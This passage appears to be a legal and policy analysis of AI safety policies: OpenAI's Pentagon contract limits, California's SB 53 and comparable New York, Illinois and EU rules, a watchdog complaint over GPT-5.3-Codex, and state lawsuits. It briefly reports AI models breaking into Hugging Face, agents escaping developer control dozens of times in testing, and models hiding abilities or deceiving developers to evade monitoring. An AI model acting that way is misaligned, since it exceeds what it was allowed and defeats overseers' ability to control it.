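Anthropic's limit on weapons would have applied whatever the law said, while OpenAI's depends on rules that include the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. The published text doesn't clearly do this, because it gives a date for one directive, on testing autonomous weapons, but refers to "Department policy" without one. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control over drones that defend a base, OpenAI would say the old requirement still applied to its models, but the Pentagon could answer that the limit covers only cases where its policy "requires" such control. An unpublished clause may settle the question, but outsiders can't rely on it.

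OpenAI's contract has looser terms than Anthropic's had, but OpenAI is better able to notice a breach. Anthropic had almost no means of checking compliance, whereas OpenAI runs its models on its own cloud service rather than on military devices, can block requests with filters, and has staff involved. It could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board, so a cloud service could not power one. Restricting the models to the cloud gives some protection, although a model in a data centre could presumably choose targets for a weapon with a reliable radio link.

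The first version of the surveillance terms lasted about three days. After a public backlash, Sam Altman admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. The new wording bars the Pentagon from deliberately tracking Americans, including with data it buys from companies. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the change.

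The amendment made the limit stricter, which is unusual when a developer's terms change under pressure. The Pentagon had just expelled one leading supplier and had reason to keep another, and OpenAI needed to satisfy the public. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow surveillance that the Pentagon regards as a by-product of something else, and the clause on weapons did not change.

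The September ruling may weaken OpenAI's position in its next negotiation. If training a model to refuse some tasks is manipulation, a filter that blocks requests from military users would seem to be manipulation too. The National Law Review warns that the law might even apply to a software company because the company can cut off customers who don't pay. OpenAI's filters are safe for now because the Pentagon agreed to them. If a later defense secretary wants them removed, OpenAI will have to decide whether to refuse and risk a designation.

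## Laws that hold developers to their own published policies

Before 2026, no American statute required an AI developer to follow its own safety policy. A California law now does. It lets the company decide nearly all of the policy's content, but requires it to publish and follow the policy. Legislators therefore don't have to guess which tests and safeguards will be useful in two years. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law does much less to limit changes to the policy, because the developer decides what it contains and can revise it.

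### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety policy, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statute, and only they face the law's fines.

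The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, the security of its model weights, and the risks of models it uses only internally. The statute doesn't set the thresholds. It requires the developer to describe its approach to outside testing, but not to have any done. A company could probably comply by writing that it consults outside assessors when its chief executive thinks they would help. But the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, whatever it contains.

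The framework has to address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are much lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which are thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

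When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain the summaries sent to the office. A developer has 15 days to tell the office about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

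SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 gives whistleblowers strong protection, but only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A covered employee may report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. If the company retaliates, the employee can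 sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists, which are the source of most of what the public knows about OpenAI's 20% computing pledge.

The maximum fine is $1m per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Private parties cannot sue a developer for breaking its framework, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

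### How a developer could weaken its policy lawfully

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that if a model passes a test of hacking ability, the company will hold it back for 60 days while outsiders check the safeguards. A finished model passes the test on 1 March.

| Date | What the developer does | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Finds that the model has crossed the threshold | Nothing to the public yet |
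| 2 March | Deletes the 60-day hold from its framework | The new text and a justification, by 1 April |
| 3 March | Releases the model | A summary of the risk assessment, its results and the outsiders' role, by the same day |
| 1 April | Publishes the amended framework | Nothing more on this change |

The developer seems to have complied throughout. Releasing the model on 1 March, before changing the framework, would have broken the law. The developer avoided this by waiting two days, and the public could have been using the model for four weeks before anyone outside the company read that the hold had been removed.

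An attorney general could reasonably argue that this developer made a misleading statement about how it manages risk, because its website still promised the 60-day hold throughout March. It would also be reasonable to argue that an amendment cannot take effect until the company publishes it, although the statute does not address the point. Both arguments would be much harder to make against a developer that published the new text on 2 March.

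The statute sets no standard for the justification, so a company could say that a competitor had released a similar model and it did not want to wait. Giving a more flattering but untrue reason would be risky. If the company publicly blamed a faulty test but its emails showed that managers were worried about the competitor, it would have made a false statement about how it manages risk. The duty to give a reason at least provides a stated reason that a court can compare with the facts.

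The 30-day rule applies only to a "material modification", which the law does not define, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted. Deleting a promised delay is surely material. It is less clear whether a court would consider it material to raise a pass mark in a technical annex, or to publish a blog post explaining how the company has always understood a disputed clause.

The fine barely changes the incentives. In the earlier example, keeping a promise to delay would have cost the developer $600m. Breaking it cost $200m in reputation, which left the developer $400m better off. A $1m fine reduces that gain to $399m. Even if a court fined the developer for a hundred separate violations, it would still gain $300m.

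SB 53 probably strengthens a promise most when the framework has strict rules for amending it. If a framework requires the board to approve changes and the company to publish them before they take effect, a chief executive who changes it alone violates it, and the attorney general can sue. Without the statute, nobody outside the company would have an obvious right to complain. The board can still relax the amendment rules, as long as it approves the change and the company publishes it first.

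### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act was tougher when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but she had already agreed with legislators to change it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments replaced a test based on computing power with California's $500m revenue threshold, and cut the maximum fines from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones.

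New York did keep one advantage, a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules as well as enforce the law (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The department regulates banks, so it is used to companies that follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose, and it can respond with new rules instead of waiting for a statute. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the state's attorney general can also enforce some of the obligations.

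Illinois went further on verification with Senate Bill 315, passed in 2026. It is the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor can find a breach that no whistleblower has reported. But if the audit only checks whether a developer followed its own framework, it will not assess whether the framework is any good.

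The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of their own policies. Developers can show that they are doing so by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to give the Commission's AI Office unredacted copies of the framework and every update, each within five business days of confirming it. Updates must come with a record of what changed and why.

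| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who learns of a changed framework | The public, within 30 days | The public, under rules modelled on California's | The AI Office, within five business days |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
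| Who enforces | The attorney general | The attorney general and the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission |

The developer in the example could not escape its duties in Europe by deleting the 60-day hold. It would still have a statutory duty to reduce the model's risks, and it would have to show the AI Office that those risks were acceptable without the hold. The fine might also be large enough to matter, since 3% of a €20bn turnover is €600m, about what the delay would have cost.

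The public sees less of these policy changes under the EU's rules than under California's. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. A European official may learn of an amendment within days and be able to demand an explanation, while the company's customers and staff may hear nothing from the regulator or the company. California's approach makes better use of developers' concern for their reputations, while the EU's makes better use of regulators' expertise. A developer that sells in both places has to satisfy both sets of rules.

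Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among about two dozen companies on the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and has to show its compliance in some other way.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

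A watchdog first accused a developer of breaking California's law about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although it wrote in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that threshold. The watchdog, The Midas Project, alleged that the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

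OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said those safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report.

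Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has not publicly acted on the complaint. No court has ruled on the dispute, and a judge would have to decide what the framework meant. Even if OpenAI acted sincerely, it could still be liable, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements about compliance, not the duty to comply. OpenAI may well have intended its reading when it wrote the framework, but it published that reading in the report that accompanied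 the release. If a company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on launch day, it has little need to amend its framework.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, found the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and be honest about it.

### A break-in outside the law

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. If so, the rule on halting development in OpenAI's framework applied, and SB 53 had by then given that rule legal force. No official has publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by continuing to work on those models.

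Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the break-in itself fell outside the law. The reason is the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 casualties or $1bn of damage). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Hundreds of AI agents can therefore attack another company without the developer having to report it within 15 days.

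Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill. In August, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wanted the state to strengthen it.

### Suing over what a company said

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

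The older laws have two advantages for Bonta. A judge can use them to order a company to change its behaviour and surrender profits, whereas a suit over a framework under SB 53 leads only to a fine. The fines under the older laws can also add up, because they are charged per violation. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both entities, but $5bn if it counted a million misled users. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of a surgical mesh, at only $1,250 per violation.

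Other states have also used consumer protection law against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026 on ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). That suit concerns the safety of ChatGPT's users. By November, at least eight states had brought such cases over the chatbot, the Associated Press reported. The states would not have needed a safety policy to sue, but a company's published assurances give a state something to compare with the company's conduct.

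Since Anthropic's listing on 19 November, its shareholders can also sue over what it tells the market, in two main ways under American securities law. Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, such as in a safety policy or a blog post, shareholders must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

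The last condition means that shareholders can't be relied on to enforce a safety policy. Suppose Anthropic falsely announced that outsiders had tested a model, and its shares fell 10% when a newspaper exposed this. Investors would have a good claim. But if the shares rose instead because the untested model sold so well, investors would have no loss to recover, however dangerous the model was. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus make it harder to sue over a costly delay, but they give less protection against a claim that the company lied about its tests.

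### Why broad promises are hard to enforce

Lawyers call general assurances puffery, and courts often dismiss claims based on them. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a shareholder suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after an ethics investigation. The shareholders argued that the company's code of conduct had misled them. The judges held that such a code is inherently aspirational and doesn't guarantee that people will always follow it. They reasoned that otherwise almost any misconduct at a company with a code of ethics would become securities fraud.

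Specific safety statements expose a company to more legal risk than vague ones. Massey Energy had boasted of its safety record before an explosion in 2010 killed 29 of its miners. A federal judge let shareholders pursue claims over its safety statements, including its published accident rates, because an accident rate is either right or wrong. Similarly, an AI developer's statement that "outside experts tested this model for 30 days" could be proved false, while "we take safety extremely seriously" would be almost useless as evidence.

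A promise is fraudulent only if the company didn't intend to keep it when it made it. A developer that sincerely planned in 2023 to pause and changed its mind in 2026 has not lied. Laws against deception can punish a company for misdescribing its safeguards, but they seldom stop it from openly withdrawing a commitment.

A company's lawyers can easily conclude from these cases that they should keep firm language to slogans and use cautious language in anything a judge might read.

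### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

The case for SB 53 is that it makes a policy harder to ignore. A developer could let a pledge to the White House lapse by forgetting it, but under SB 53 it has to keep a commitment or change it and give a reason. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

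The argument against these laws is that they penalize developers only for breaking promises they chose to make, which gives developers a reason to promise less. In 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. If a legally binding framework contained the same deadline today, that admission could lead to a fine of up to $1m and would give plaintiffs evidence to use in court. A sensible developer would respond by replacing "every three months" with "regularly". A company with billions in revenue may not worry about a modest fine, but it might worry about the lawsuits that could follow an official finding.

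The two leading developers have written separate documents for regulators. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. There are innocent reasons to do this, since the statutes use their own definitions and a regulator needs a document that follows them. But a company with two documents can also keep its more ambitious promises in the one that the law may not enforce.

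Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. If Anthropic's legal framework under SB 53 was its separate compliance document, the removal may not have counted as a modification under the statute. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons that day anyway, so the public lost no information in this case.

The law shouldn't be blamed for that change, because companies were already writing vague policies before Newsom signed SB 53. Holden Karnofsky began arguing for the rewrite in February 2025, seven months before the signing, citing competition and impossible safeguards. xAI dropped the specific thresholds from its draft policy the month before the signing. Phrases such as "may consider" were already common in the policies that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025.

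The law seems to have made developers' accounts of what they do more reliable without doing much to preserve expensive promises. This is still useful, because a false claim about testing is riskier than it was in 2025. The law's discouragement of ambitious promises matters less when the most ambitious ones were already disappearing, but it will become a greater concern if fines increase. A legislature that wants heavier penalties should probably also set some minimum content, as the EU has done, so that a company can't reduce its exposure by promising less. *Trust but Verify* treats the level of detail in the frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

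### Pre-emption by Congress

Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law where the two conflict or where Congress decides to regulate a field exclusively. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A Pentagon contract that required immediate delivery of a model might therefore override a promised delay.

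On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies have to persuade a court, or Congress has to legislate. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois passed its law the following year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks despite federal opposition, and also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

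California Attorney General Rob Bonta has opposed all three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI, by his office's count. But in 2026 he and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately, his office said.

On 16 October Politico published Anthropic's own proposal, a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

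Congress had not passed a law displacing SB 53 by early December 2026, so California can still enforce it. If a federal law displaced it without imposing a similar duty, developers' policies would become voluntary again in California, and a company could ignore its framework without amending it. Repeal by California's legislature would have the same effect, but pre-emption is being negotiated in Congress, where California has only a small share of the votes.
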